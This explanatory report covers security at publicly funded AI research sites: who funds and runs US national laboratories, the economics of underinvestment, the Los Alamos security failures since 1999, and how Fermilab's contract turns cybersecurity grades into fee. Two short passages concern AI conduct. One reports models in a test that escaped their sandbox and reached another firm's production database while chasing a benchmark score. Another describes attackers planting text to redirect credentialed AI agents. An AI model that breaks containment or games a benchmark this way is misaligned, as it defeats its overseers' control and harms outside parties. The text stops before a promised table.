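# Security in publicly funded AI research

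## What publicly funded AI research must protect, and why security might come second

Publicly funded AI research is work on artificial intelligence that governments pay for through national laboratories, shared computing centres and university grants. Some of it produces new AI models, and much of it applies models to physics, medicine, weather or weapons. Intruders can copy this work, tamper with it, or take over the machines for their own use. Security often comes second to scientific output, so engineers build a system for speed, open it to users, and fit security into the time and money left over. A security-first approach sets security requirements, money and authority before anyone designs the system, and lets security concerns delay or limit its use.

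### Who pays and who runs the work

The US Department of Energy (DOE) budgeted about $21 billion for research and development in fiscal 2025, but contractors run all but one of its 17 national laboratories. The government owns the sites and the supercomputers, while the contractor, which may be a university, a company or a non-profit, hires the staff and manages the work. These and other contracts take more than 90 per cent of the department's annual budget, according to *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), a yearly list of weaknesses by the department's own auditor, the Office of Inspector General. The people who guard a laboratory's computers therefore work for the contractor, although the public owns the machines and much of what an intruder could take from them.

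Shared computing centres serve researchers from many institutions, who apply for time on a machine that few of them could buy. Some centres are inside national laboratories, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge in the United States, while others stand alone, such as the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They provide high-performance computing (HPC), meaning large shared supercomputers used for simulation and AI training. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems of up to tens of thousands of separate computers, or nodes, connected by networks fast enough for them to work as one.

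A university grant spreads responsibility further. An agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a project, the university employs the researchers and runs the campus network, and the computing may happen at a third institution. The university usually pays for IT security out of indirect costs, or overhead, the share of a grant or contract that covers common services. At a rate of 50 per cent, a project with $1 million of direct costs brings in up to $500,000 of overhead. Security competes for that money with buildings, libraries and accounting.

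### What there is to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Training leaves many copies in the form of regular snapshots, which engineers at the Swiss centre report in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) can run to terabytes across thousands of files. HPC systems also store other people's data, which Guo and colleagues say includes sensitive research data, personal information and intellectual property, some of it covered by health-privacy law.

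Code needs protection both because it is valuable and because attackers can use it to get into a laboratory's systems. Researchers write much of their own software and take the rest from open sources, so a laboratory depends on a software supply chain, which is the outside code, packages and containers (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run) that its systems use. An attacker who corrupts one widely used package reaches every machine that installs it.

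User accounts give access to all of this at once. Guo and colleagues explain that many supercomputers separate users by little more than ordinary file permissions, and that full administrative control of one node may give control of every node, depending on how staff have configured the system. Computing time is also an asset to protect, because an intruder or a dishonest user can run private work on a public machine.

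The correctness of results is the hardest of these assets to monitor. Besides deleting files, an attacker can alter them or insert false data, and the experiment then finishes normally with a wrong answer. Centres often keep no backup of user data because there is too much of it, so a researcher who discovers the change may have no clean copy to restore.

According to the Inspector General, threats to the department increasingly come from state-sponsored military and intelligence organisations, terrorist groups and international crime organisations. Guo and colleagues add suppliers and malicious or careless insiders. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes a newer risk from AI agents that hold valid credentials on a supercomputer. Researchers have already used such agents to run molecular-dynamics work on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. An attacker who can place text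 where an agent will read it may be able to redirect the agent without stealing a password. The paper maps this threat but reports no attack success rates, so it is still unknown how often such an attack would work on a real system.

### Three meanings of security

People in this field use the word "security" for three activities, and money for one does not buy the others.

Protecting the research programme means keeping the assets above from intrusion, theft and tampering. Research security means protecting research against improper foreign influence and transfer, mainly by checking people, funding and partners. It grew out of worries, described in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), that other countries were taking advantage of the openness of American academic research. That report is by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. NSF commissioned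 its first JASON study of research security to understand foreign governments' threats to basic research, and in fiscal 2021 ordered a separate one on cybersecurity at its major facilities.

Research on making AI systems secure is a scientific subject, which a laboratory may study whatever the state of its own network. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank topics for it on the advice of more than 20 leaders and experts. Their list includes tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and rules for what AI agents may do. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell such services, as the paper discloses.)

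The three overlap, since a foreign government can benefit from a stolen password just as it can from a bad partnership. But a laboratory could vet every foreign visitor and publish good papers on defending AI agents while running outdated software on its own login servers. The question of why security comes second is mainly about protecting systems such as these servers.

Two US instruments set the official standard for protecting them. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires federal agencies to run information security programmes and have them evaluated every year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) is one such evaluation, for fiscal 2024.

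The other instrument, NIST SP 800-53, is the government's main catalogue of security controls for federal information systems. A control is a single safeguard, such as a second proof of identity at login. Agencies start from a baseline set of controls matched to the harm a breach could do, then adjust it. NIST has adapted 60 of the controls for supercomputers, taking performance into account. Its notice of the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, lists protecting AI models as one reason to secure these machines.

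### Who bears the loss

There are five main candidates for an explanation:

- The party that pays for protection bears only part of the loss when protection fails.
- Rewards follow scientific output.
- Controls slow down computing and collaboration.
- Openness is the norm of basic research and its legal default.
- Authority over security is divided.

A rival view holds that there is little to explain, because open research contains little worth stealing and modest security is therefore reasonable.

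The argument about who bears the loss comes from the economics of information security, a field that owes much to *Why Information Security is Hard*, a short 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. His opening example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. The example also shows that a larger security budget does not necessarily mean better security.

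Another of his cases, borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, concerns home computers that attackers hijack to flood other people's websites. An owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect the machine itself, but not even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey by Anderson and Moore, treats such effects as externalities, which are side-effects of a transaction on third parties, like smoke from a coal fire. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) similarly concludes that externalities may make it rational for companies to spend less on security than society would want.

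Suppose that a break-in at a hypothetical laboratory would cost everyone affected $50 million, and that a new control would lower the yearly chance of one from 12 per cent to 2 per cent. The control would cost $2 million a year and reduce the expected loss by 10 per cent of $50 million, or $5 million a year. Of that $5 million, the laboratory itself would bear $1 million, in repairs and lost working time. The other $4 million would fall on outside users whose projects stop, other centres that the intruder reaches next, and the taxpayers who paid for the stolen work.

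| Per year, in $ million | Laboratory | Public as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of the control | 2 | 2 |
| Net gain | −1 | +3 |

The laboratory declines, which is rational for it even though the public would gain $3 million. A laboratory that bears a share *s* of an expected loss *L* will buy a control of cost *c* only if *sL* is greater than *c*, whereas the public gains whenever *L* is greater than *c*. Here the laboratory would buy the control only if it bore more than 40 per cent of the loss. A funder could raise the laboratory's share above that level with penalties, contribute more than $1 million of the cost, or order the control. An order without money is an unfunded mandate, which still leaves the laboratory $1 million worse off and gives it reason to do only the minimum.

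Shared computing widens the gap between private and public loss. Many centres use federated access, in which one institution accepts user identities checked by another. Anderson and Moore describe systems whose safety depends on the least careful member, like an island where each family builds its own stretch of the flood wall. Adding members makes such a system less reliable. They also cite a model in which airlines choose not to screen luggage transferred from carriers they believe to be careful. A centre that trusts a university's login checks is in much the same position.

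The theory can also predict too much spending. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who picks among several defenders and finds that each may overspend, because part of the benefit comes from diverting the attacker to somebody else's network. The same paper argues, by analogy and without a formal proof, that defenders spend too little on pooling warning signs across organisations. Which effect dominates probably depends on what the thief wants, because a well-guarded centre will divert someone looking for any free supercomputer but not someone after a particular model.

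Most of this work assumes a private owner. At a contractor-run laboratory, the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, so the $2 million comes out of a research budget rather than anyone's profit. The government also owns the laboratory and would cover much of the wider loss. It could readily pay for the control, so where it doesn't, the reason cannot only be that one party pays for security while another bears the loss.

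### Rewards, speed, openness and authority

Incentives may explain part of the rest. Scientists build careers on published results, and preventing a break-in rarely gives them anything to publish. An operating contractor earns a performance fee that depends on yearly grades. Guo and colleagues write that most HPC systems put their resources into maximum performance rather than into acquiring and running security tools. Designers often leave out spare capacity and backup systems for the same reason. Anderson saw a similar pattern in commercial software, where firms racing for market share ship first and repair later. He called this "perfectly rational behaviour", and a laboratory director competing for the next supercomputer might describe putting performance before security the same way.

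Security controls can also slow computing work. Nodes often read each other's memory directly for speed, which bypasses the core of the operating system and its protections. Malware scanners made for single computers are too slow for a petabyte of files, and running them can delay users' jobs. Restarting a node between users clears leftover data but takes the node out of service. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025), a paper about the Oak Ridge computing facility, also lists security constraints among the obstacles to collaboration within and between centres. However, the login nodes that face the internet work much like ordinary business servers, and Guo and colleagues note that general security tools can harden them. The need for speed is therefore a poor reason for weak logins, even though it is a good reason to forgo a full malware scan.

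National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, makes unrestricted publication the default for federally funded basic research. JASON revisited the directive in a 2019 study. According to slides from COGR, an association of US research universities, the study's view was that foreign threats should be taken seriously but openness is often a net benefit to national security. The commitment to openness only partly explains weak protection, because a policy of publishing results doesn't address whether accounts are exposed or data can be altered. Openness can still shape habits, though, by making staff feel that they must justify restricting access but not granting it.

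Authority over security at DOE is also divided. The department's rules let the heads of its programmes tailor controls to their own missions and risks, and the Inspector General reports that it has no central structure for overseeing risk across all its sites. Some sites take direction on cybersecurity from the local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer, and some officials have resisted that officer's requests as "unfunded mandates". Contracts complicate this further, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) lists outdated contract terms among its findings. So the owner in the invented example, who would gain $3 million, may have nobody with both the money and the authority to buy the control.

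### The case for modest security

The rival view rests on the fact that most open science is eventually published. Von Welch (2021), in *Cybersecurity for Science*, uses "open science" loosely for fields that compliance rules do not govern, such as astronomy, climate and geology. A thief who copies a telescope's data a few months before release gains little. *Trusted CI Experiences in Cybersecurity and Service to Open Science* (2019), an account of NSF's cybersecurity centre, also says that such fields have a relatively low need for confidentiality, and that their researchers have traditionally worried less about attack than banks or medical researchers have.

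JASON made the most careful case for this position when it studied NSF's 18 major facilities, which range from telescopes to research ships. It advised against prescriptive rules because they would fit such different facilities badly, waste resources and lag behind the threats. It said cybersecurity budgets should match the perceived risk of an incident, which may be unrelated to what a facility cost to build. JASON still asked for adequate resources and for cybersecurity plans to be an integral part of new facilities. In its *JASON Report on Facilities Cybersecurity*, NSF accepts all seven of JASON's recommendations.

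The economics can support this view as easily as oppose it. If the control in the example prevented $1.5 million of expected loss instead of $5 million, buying it would lose the public $500,000 a year, and the laboratory would be right to refuse. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the loss, which includes more than lost confidentiality. As the Trusted CI account points out, ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, lets criminals make money from any sort of data, and even published data have to be correct. AI also adds secrets to fields that had few, but a laboratory that plans to release its model weights loses little if someone copies them early and a lot if someone alters them.

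A newer objection is that attacks now take less effort. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) builds on the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was never well defended, but was safe because the few people able to find its flaws had better uses for their time. AI now finds such flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can run the same searches, but they must still repair the flaws they find. Sistany cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38 per cent the year before. The figures are not specific to laboratories, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview only against poorly defended networks. Still, research groups that relied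 on attackers' lack of interest have lost some of that protection.

A security breach may not even require a hostile actor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, in an internal test without the usual safeguards, had escaped their closed environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to raise a benchmark score, and nobody had told them to attack anything.

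## Los Alamos from 1999: attempts to put security first

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was the first US nuclear weapons laboratory. The University of California ran it under contract from 1943 to 2006. From 1999 the White House, Congress and the Department of Energy tried to make security the laboratory's first priority. They reorganised the department, stopped the laboratory's work for months and cut the university's fee. Los Alamos clearly held secrets worth stealing, which rules out one explanation for weak security there and makes its history a good test of the others.

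### The 1999 report

In 1995 a US intelligence agency obtained a secret Chinese document that described seven American nuclear warheads. Senior officials gradually concluded that the Department of Energy was bad at catching spies, and in February 1998 President Clinton signed a directive ordering it to reform. In March 1999 he asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. The Arms Control Association traces this request to the Cox Report, by a congressional committee that had investigated Chinese acquisition of US secrets. In April the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, confirmed that someone had moved classified weapons codes at Los Alamos onto an unclassified computer system.

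The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) published its findings that June as *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*. A panel of four, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, had interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. The panel wrote that the Department of Energy had the worst record on secrecy its members had encountered. It was certain that spies had taken some weapons information, but it could not say how much damage this had done. The warhead information had circulated for over a decade among the laboratories, the armed forces and private contractors, and could have come from any of them, although investigators had looked only at bomb designers in the laboratories.

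Physical protection was fairly good. Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed guard, and the panel found few cases of outsiders forcing their way into any of the laboratories. Computer security was much weaker. In 1986 inspectors had warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could strip the classified label from a file and move it to the open part of the system undetected. In 1999 Richardson announced a very similar breach.

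The panel blamed a culture of "low regard for and, at times, hostility to security issues". Nuclear physicists tended to doubt that outsiders understood their work well enough to judge its risks, and competition for contracts, talent and money distracted managers. One laboratory, told to monitor its outgoing email, checked the messages but not the attached files. Officials at another site at first refused to fix a weakness because nobody had assigned a probability to the loss. The panel cited this as an example of neglect, but the economics of security would also predict it, because a manager who has to weigh a certain cost against a loss of unknown likelihood will often decide not to spend the money.

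Divided authority made it easy to refuse reforms. Until early 1999 Sandia, another weapons laboratory, answered to nine security organisations within the department. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they usually answered "It depends." Many offices held security money and could divert it to other purposes. Spending on safeguards and security had fallen by about a third in a decade. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so staff who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A deputy secretary drew up a list of security measures in late 1996, and the department dropped them after he left.

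The panel did not accept that the department was too poor to improve its security. The department had a budget of $18 billion a year, yet after Richardson shut down the weapons laboratories' computers for several weeks in 1999, an employee could still copy secrets to a tape and walk out with it. However, the panel also heard that White House budget officials had repeatedly resisted requests to fund the reforms Clinton had ordered.

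### A separate agency

The panel proposed moving the weapons laboratories out of the department's ordinary chain of command and into either a fully independent agency, like NASA, or a semi-autonomous one inside the department, whose director would report only to the Energy Secretary. Either agency would have its own security chief, a director serving at least five years, and a budget that Congress would keep separate to prevent its diversion. Contractors would still run the laboratories, but the agency would withhold performance fees, the payments a contractor earns above its costs, from any that failed to meet its security standards.

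Its model for security was the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates US spy satellites and whose approach was close to security-first. Security officials there helped plan each satellite, so the design covered their requirements along with the solar cells and thrusters. Most security spending came from each satellite programme's own budget. A security official took part in every management decision, with a vote equal to any programme manager's.

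The panel had weak evidence that this would work at a laboratory. It described the previous 20 years as "a controlled experiment of a sort", in which NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had produced good science with respectable security while the Energy Department had not. But those agencies differ from a weapons laboratory in size, mission and staff as well as in structure. There was also a reasonable case against giving security a separate chief and budget, because a laboratory director who controls only the research money can blame somebody else for a breach. The satellite agency had partly avoided this problem by making its ordinary managers responsible for security too.

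Congress chose the semi-autonomous version. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a separately organised agency within the department. The panel had warned that reorganisation would almost certainly not be enough, because security depended mostly on the attitudes of laboratory staff.

In 2001 the audit office of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked the vaults and computers that held the most sensitive secrets at Los Alamos and Sandia. It concluded in *Nuclear Security* that both laboratories had put the department's access rules into effect. But the rules were vague about how to document who needed to see what, so managers interpreted them very differently.

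### The 2004 stoppage

Los Alamos kept many of its secrets on disks and removable hard drives, which are easy to lose. The Los Angeles Times reported in *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* that the university had stopped some computer operations after the laboratory lost track of ten classified disks, which staff might have destroyed without recording it. After such reports in late 2003, the laboratory moved much of the information to secure networks and cut its stock of classified removable media from more than 80,000 items to about 35,000.

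On 7 July 2004 staff reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 15 July the director, Peter Nanos, halted all work with classified removable media, and the next day he suspended all but critical activities at the laboratory.

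GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that managers then sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. They rated 341 as low risk, including administration and unclassified computing, 25 as moderate risk, and 18 as high risk, such as work with nuclear materials or classified media. Low-risk work could resume once supervisors had met each employee individually and staff had completed required reading and training. Riskier work needed a self-assessment, a review board and the approval of both the director and NNSA's local manager. All the low-risk work was cleared to restart by 18 August and all the moderate-risk work by 16 December, but the stoppage did not officially end until 27 May 2005.

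The two disks had never existed. Someone had entered inventory numbers for them in the laboratory's records, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake. Nanos said that someone had signed an inventory sheet although no inventory had taken place, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. An accurate sheet might have settled the matter within days. The laboratory dismissed two people.

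During the stoppage, review teams listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which needed attention before work could restart. The laboratory destroyed about 15,000 more disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 vaults run by security specialists. That August, the department's Inspector General separately found weak control of notebook computers, including classified ones (Route Fifty, *Auditors rip Los Alamos over lax PC controls*, 2004).

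### What the stoppage cost

The laboratory estimated that the stoppage cost $121 million, while NNSA estimated $370 million. GAO judged neither figure accurate, because for the first six months the laboratory had no accounting code for time spent on the stoppage. The laboratory based its estimate on the share of each unit's work that was still suspended. NNSA could not check those shares, so it counted a unit's whole labour cost until all of its activities had resumed. GAO gave the example of a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, with 40 per cent going to low-risk work, 50 per cent to moderate-risk work and 10 per cent to high-risk work. If only the low-risk work had resumed, the laboratory's method would count $6,000 a day and NNSA's would count $10,000.

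| Work that has resumed | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA also added a full share of overhead, $154 million, and called its total an upper bound. The laboratory left out most of the overhead that supported suspended work, which would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. Neither total included the later repair of some 3,000 less urgent problems.

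A narrower halt was much cheaper. On 23 July the department ordered all its sites to stop work with the most sensitive removable media until they had counted them. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, and those other than Los Alamos reported a total cost of $13.2 million. The comparison is rough, because most of those figures were estimates and Los Alamos was also dealing with safety failures, but it suggests that much of the expense at Los Alamos came from stopping work that had nothing to do with the disks.

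Neither total reflects the scientists' lost work well. The laboratory sent visiting researchers home from its high-field magnets, and users lost at least 135 magnet-days. It cancelled a course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field untrained. A project to dispose of surplus weapons material lost $14 million, by NNSA's estimate. The laboratory's supercomputers kept running for users elsewhere, but its own scientists could do no classified computing until mid-September. Yet almost all the major programmes had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005, and the weapons programme moved only one major delivery date. Managers did this partly by cancelling less important tests and using up spare time in their schedules, which left less room for unexpected problems.

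Many staff thought the requirements were excessive even before the stoppage. According to a 2001 report to the laboratory's management, cited by GAO, employees believed that safety, security and environmental rules hindered scientific achievement. Brad Lee Holian, a physicist at the laboratory, argued in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture at Los Alamos?* (2004) that the accident record did not support the charge of recklessness. NNSA's local manager, by contrast, told GAO that the laboratory was ten years behind other department sites in safety practice. Both could be right, because a laboratory may have few accidents and still ignore its own procedures.

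The reformers, like the scientists, worried about recruitment. The Rudman panel noted that foreign citizens earned 40 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 1995, and that weapons laboratories depended on attracting the best of them. It therefore wanted foreign visits to continue under closer control. The panel had no figures on how many scientists stricter security would drive away, and GAO did not measure resignations after the stoppage, so the effect on recruitment remains uncertain.

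### Who paid

Taxpayers paid nearly all the cost of halting work. The contract let the university recover reasonable costs, including those of stopping work for safety or security, and NNSA questioned only $14.3 million. Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees the department, objected that taxpayers should not have to pay for the university's ineptitude, according to the committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*.

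The university itself received a fee of $2.9 million for fiscal 2004, down from $6.8 million the year before. It could have earned up to $8.7 million, a fixed $3.5 million plus a performance fee of up to $5.2 million. NNSA (2005) rated the laboratory's operations unsatisfactory, which cost the university $2.1 million. NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, thought this too small for the failings involved and took away just over $3 million more. NNSA still rated the laboratory's scientific and other mission work "good".

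This was the largest fee cut any national laboratory had suffered, and a university spokesman told Government Executive, "We got walloped and unfortunately we deserved it" (*Nuclear agency withholds more than $5 million from Los Alamos operator*, 2005). But the $5.1 million NNSA withheld was about 4 per cent of the laboratory's estimate of the stoppage's cost, and just over 1 per cent of NNSA's upper bound. Even the maximum fee was less than half a per cent of the roughly $2 billion the laboratory spent each year. In the previous section's invented example, a worthwhile control paid for itself only if the laboratory bore more than 40 per cent of the loss. The university bore a far smaller share through its fee, so it had much less financial reason to spend on prevention.

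Losing the contract was a bigger threat. In 2003, after failures in the laboratory's business practices, the department had announced that it would open the contract to competition for the first time. The terms it then offered bidders also put more money at stake, with a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, 70 per cent of it dependent on performance. The new contractor could also earn up to 13 extra years, known as an award term. GAO objected that a score of 85 per cent would be enough to qualify for an extra year, whereas Sandia's contractor needed 90 per cent, the threshold for "outstanding". (The next section covers present fee rules.)

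### Classified files in a private home

The University of California kept a part in running the laboratory as a member of Los Alamos National Security, the consortium that took over in June 2006. The engineering company Bechtel was also a member.

Four months later, local police raided a home containing a methamphetamine laboratory and found classified material from Los Alamos, according to Physics Today's *DOE fines LANL managers* (2007). The department's Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, told Congress that the material included electronic images of classified documents and more than 200 paper documents. His *Testimony of Greg Friedman* (2007) traces it to a subcontractor's project to scan the Los Alamos archives. A worker on the project said she had taken the files home to catch up on her scanning, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, according to Campus Safety's *Nuclear Laboratory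 Fined $3 Million for Lab Breach* (2007).

The laboratory had spent two years reducing and locking up its removable media, yet an insider could still copy files onto a portable device. The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper at the university's Santa Barbara campus, reported the department's allegation that it had asked in March 2006 for certain computer ports to be removed and that the university had not acted before its contract ended on 31 May. If so, the laboratory knew about a cheap remedy and was slow to apply it.

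In July 2007 NNSA proposed penalties of $3 million for the university, the largest the department had ever assessed, and $300,000 for the new consortium, Government Technology reported. The university replied that it was no longer the main manager when the breach came to light, and that the worker was a subcontractor's employee. NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) holds it liable anyway, under a section of the Atomic Energy Act on protecting classified matter. In December NNSA (2007) accepted a $2.8 million settlement in which the university took responsibility and gave up its right to go to court.

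### Whether the reorganisation worked

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes the 2006 breach as the latest in a series of prominent security incidents spanning almost a decade, and calls for long-term strategies to improve security and oversight. That series covers most of NNSA's early years. But a count of incidents is a poor measure of security, because better controls reveal more failures. In the false alarm of 2004, the laboratory reported disks missing only because it kept numbered records of its disks.

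*A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, published in 2014, is the most thorough assessment of the agency. It was written by a panel that Congress had set up under Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. The report concludes that the semi-autonomous arrangement had failed. NNSA had built up its own headquarters staff without freeing itself from the department's, so the two duplicated each other's work and neither was clearly in charge. The panel advised Congress to reverse its 1999 remedy and put the agency back under the Energy Secretary's direct control, but Congress kept NNSA as it was.

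The Augustine-Mies panel examined management in general, including cost overruns and ageing buildings, so its findings are only indirectly relevant to computer security. But like the Rudman panel 15 years earlier, it found that too many officials could give the laboratories orders and too few were accountable for the results. Creating NNSA had added another layer of management without removing the old ones.

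Later audits found similar gaps in cybersecurity. In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), GAO reported that NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic practices for managing cyber risk. Three of NNSA's seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, even though a subcontractor's employee had caused the 2006 breach. (A later section covers the most recent audits.)

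The changes at Los Alamos never fully tested a security-first approach. Officials gained the power to stop work and to punish the contractor, but they used both powers after something had gone wrong. The Rudman panel had admired the satellite agency because its security staff helped to design each system from the start. Moving the laboratories to a new agency did not by itself give their security staff that role.

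### Classified weapons work and open AI research

Much of this history depends on the law and purpose of classified work. Losing one disk of warhead data could do lasting harm, so a laboratory might reasonably stop work to look for two missing ones. Its staff need security clearances, and the department can fine a contractor for mishandling classified matter. An open AI project that plans to publish its data and model needs little of this, although it still has to prevent tampering.

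An AI model that its owner does not intend to release is a closer match, because a thief needs only one copy of its weights. For such a model, the most useful lesson from Los Alamos may be the lab's reduction of its disks and drives from over 80,000 to 20,000. Training an AI model also leaves many copies, and a centre has fewer to watch if it deletes old snapshots and keeps the rest in one controlled place. The false inventory sheet is a reason to have computers record who copies what, instead of relying on signatures. Los Alamos now runs AI models too, so the two kinds of work increasingly share a site.

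Shared computing centres can also learn from how the laboratory stopped work. It ranked its activities by risk only after the halt began, and 89 per cent turned out to be low risk. A centre that ranks its systems in advance could shut off a suspect login server or storage system while unrelated jobs continue, and could record the cost from the first day.

The financial lesson from Los Alamos is harder to apply to AI research. Public money covered most of the cost of failure at Los Alamos, as it probably would at a publicly funded AI laboratory. But NNSA could at least cut the contractor's fee and put the contract out to bid, whereas a university working on a research grant earns no performance fee that its funder could cut.

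## What a laboratory operator earns for security: the Fermilab contract

Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab) is a particle-physics laboratory near Chicago. The Department of Energy owns it, and Fermi Forward Discovery Group has operated it under contract since January 2025. The contract is public and shows how yearly grades are converted into money, so one can work out what a contractor at a civilian laboratory can gain or lose depending on how well it protects its computers.

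Fermilab works mainly on physics rather than AI, but the Department of Energy uses the same grading structure and scoring scale for the contractors at all ten laboratories of its Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. The ten include Argonne and Oak Ridge, where researchers also use the supercomputers for AI.

The contractor has no guaranteed fee. The Department of Energy's *Prime Contract No. 89243024CSC000002* (2025) sets the base fee at zero and the maximum performance fee at $5,147,000 for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The maximum is just under 1 per cent of the $531 million in estimated costs used to calculate it. The government reimburses the contractor's costs separately.

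The same contract requires the contractor to keep costs down, get as much research as it can out of each dollar, and protect the department's property, facilities and intellectual assets. These duties can conflict because money spent on security reduces research output per dollar unless it prevents a loss, and prevented losses are hard to measure.

### How grades become a fee

The fiscal 2026 grading rules are in the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025), which both sides signed in October 2025. Fermilab's *FFDG Substantive Modifications* lists five later amendments, the last from July 2026. The rules set eight goals, of which three concern science, four concern management, and one concerns the contractor's leadership and counts towards both.

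| Goal | Part of | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mission accomplishment | Science | At least 30% |
| 2. Design, construction and operation of research facilities | Science | The remainder, at most 45% |
| 3. Science and technology programme management | Science | 25% |
| 4. Leadership and stewardship | Both | 25% of each final score |
| 5. Safety, health and environment | Management | 30% |
| 6. Business systems | Management | 30% |
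| 7. Facilities and infrastructure | Management | 25% |
| 8. Security and emergency management | Management | 15% |

The exact weights of goals 1 and 2 depend on how much the Department of Energy spends on each. The management weights are the same as in its *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025), which covered the previous year.

Each goal has several weighted objectives. Goal 8 has three: cybersecurity (40 per cent), physical security (40 per cent) and emergency management (20 per cent). The offices that fund research at a laboratory also grade its science, and their opinions count in proportion to their spending. The department's local site office grades the management goals, and the leaders of the Office of Science grade the leadership goal.

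Scores run from 0 to 4.3. If G1 to G8 are the scores for the eight goals, and w1 and w2 are the weights of the first two, the calculation is:

- Science score = 0.75 × (w1 × G1 + w2 × G2 + 0.25 × G3) + 0.25 × G4
- Management score = 0.75 × (0.30 × G5 + 0.30 × G6 + 0.25 × G7 + 0.15 × G8) + 0.25 × G4
- Fee = maximum fee × science percentage × management multiplier

The department rounds both scores to the nearest tenth and reads the percentage and the multiplier from a scale:

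| Score | Grade | Science percentage | Management multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1–4.3 | A+ | 100% | 100% |
| 3.8–4.0 | A | 97% | 100% |
| 3.5–3.7 | A− | 94% | 100% |
| 3.1–3.4 | B+ | 91% | 100% |
| 2.8–3.0 | B | 88% | 95% |
| 2.5–2.7 | B− | 85% | 90% |
| 2.1–2.4 | C+ | 75% | 85% |
| 1.8–2.0 | C | 50% | 75% |
| 1.1–1.7 | C− | 0% | 60% |
| 0–1.0 | D or F | 0% | 0% |

A B+ means that the contractor meets expectations. Higher science grades raise the fee all the way up to an A+, but management grades above a B+ do not raise it further. A C− in science eliminates the whole fee, while a C− in management leaves 60 per cent of it.

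The definition of a B+ in management also puts science first, requiring the contractor's systems to fully support the laboratory's current and planned scientific work. Performance that could harm the mission or the department's reputation earns a lower grade, so in principle an assessor can mark down a serious weakness before anyone exploits it. To earn more than a B+, a contractor generally has to help improve operations at other laboratories or win recognition from outside experts, which the department says it does not routinely expect.

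### What a cybersecurity grade is worth

Cybersecurity accounts for 4.5 per cent of the management score. It makes up 40 per cent of Goal 8, which makes up 15 per cent of the management goals, and those goals make up 75 per cent of the score. The objective for internal audit and quality has the same weight as cybersecurity, while financial management has 5.6 per cent and worker health and safety 14.6 per cent.

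If a contractor scores 3.3, a B+, on everything, its science percentage is 91 and its management multiplier is 100, so it earns $4,683,770 of the possible $5,147,000. It would earn the same fee if its cybersecurity score alone changed to 4.3, the highest possible, or to zero, the lowest. A 4.3 would raise the management score by 0.045 to 3.345, which rounds to 3.3. A zero would lower the management score to 3.15, which rounds to 3.2, still a B+.

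The next table compares these changes with equal changes in all of Goal 8 and in Goal 1, the main science goal, weighted at its minimum of 30 per cent. All other scores stay at 3.3.

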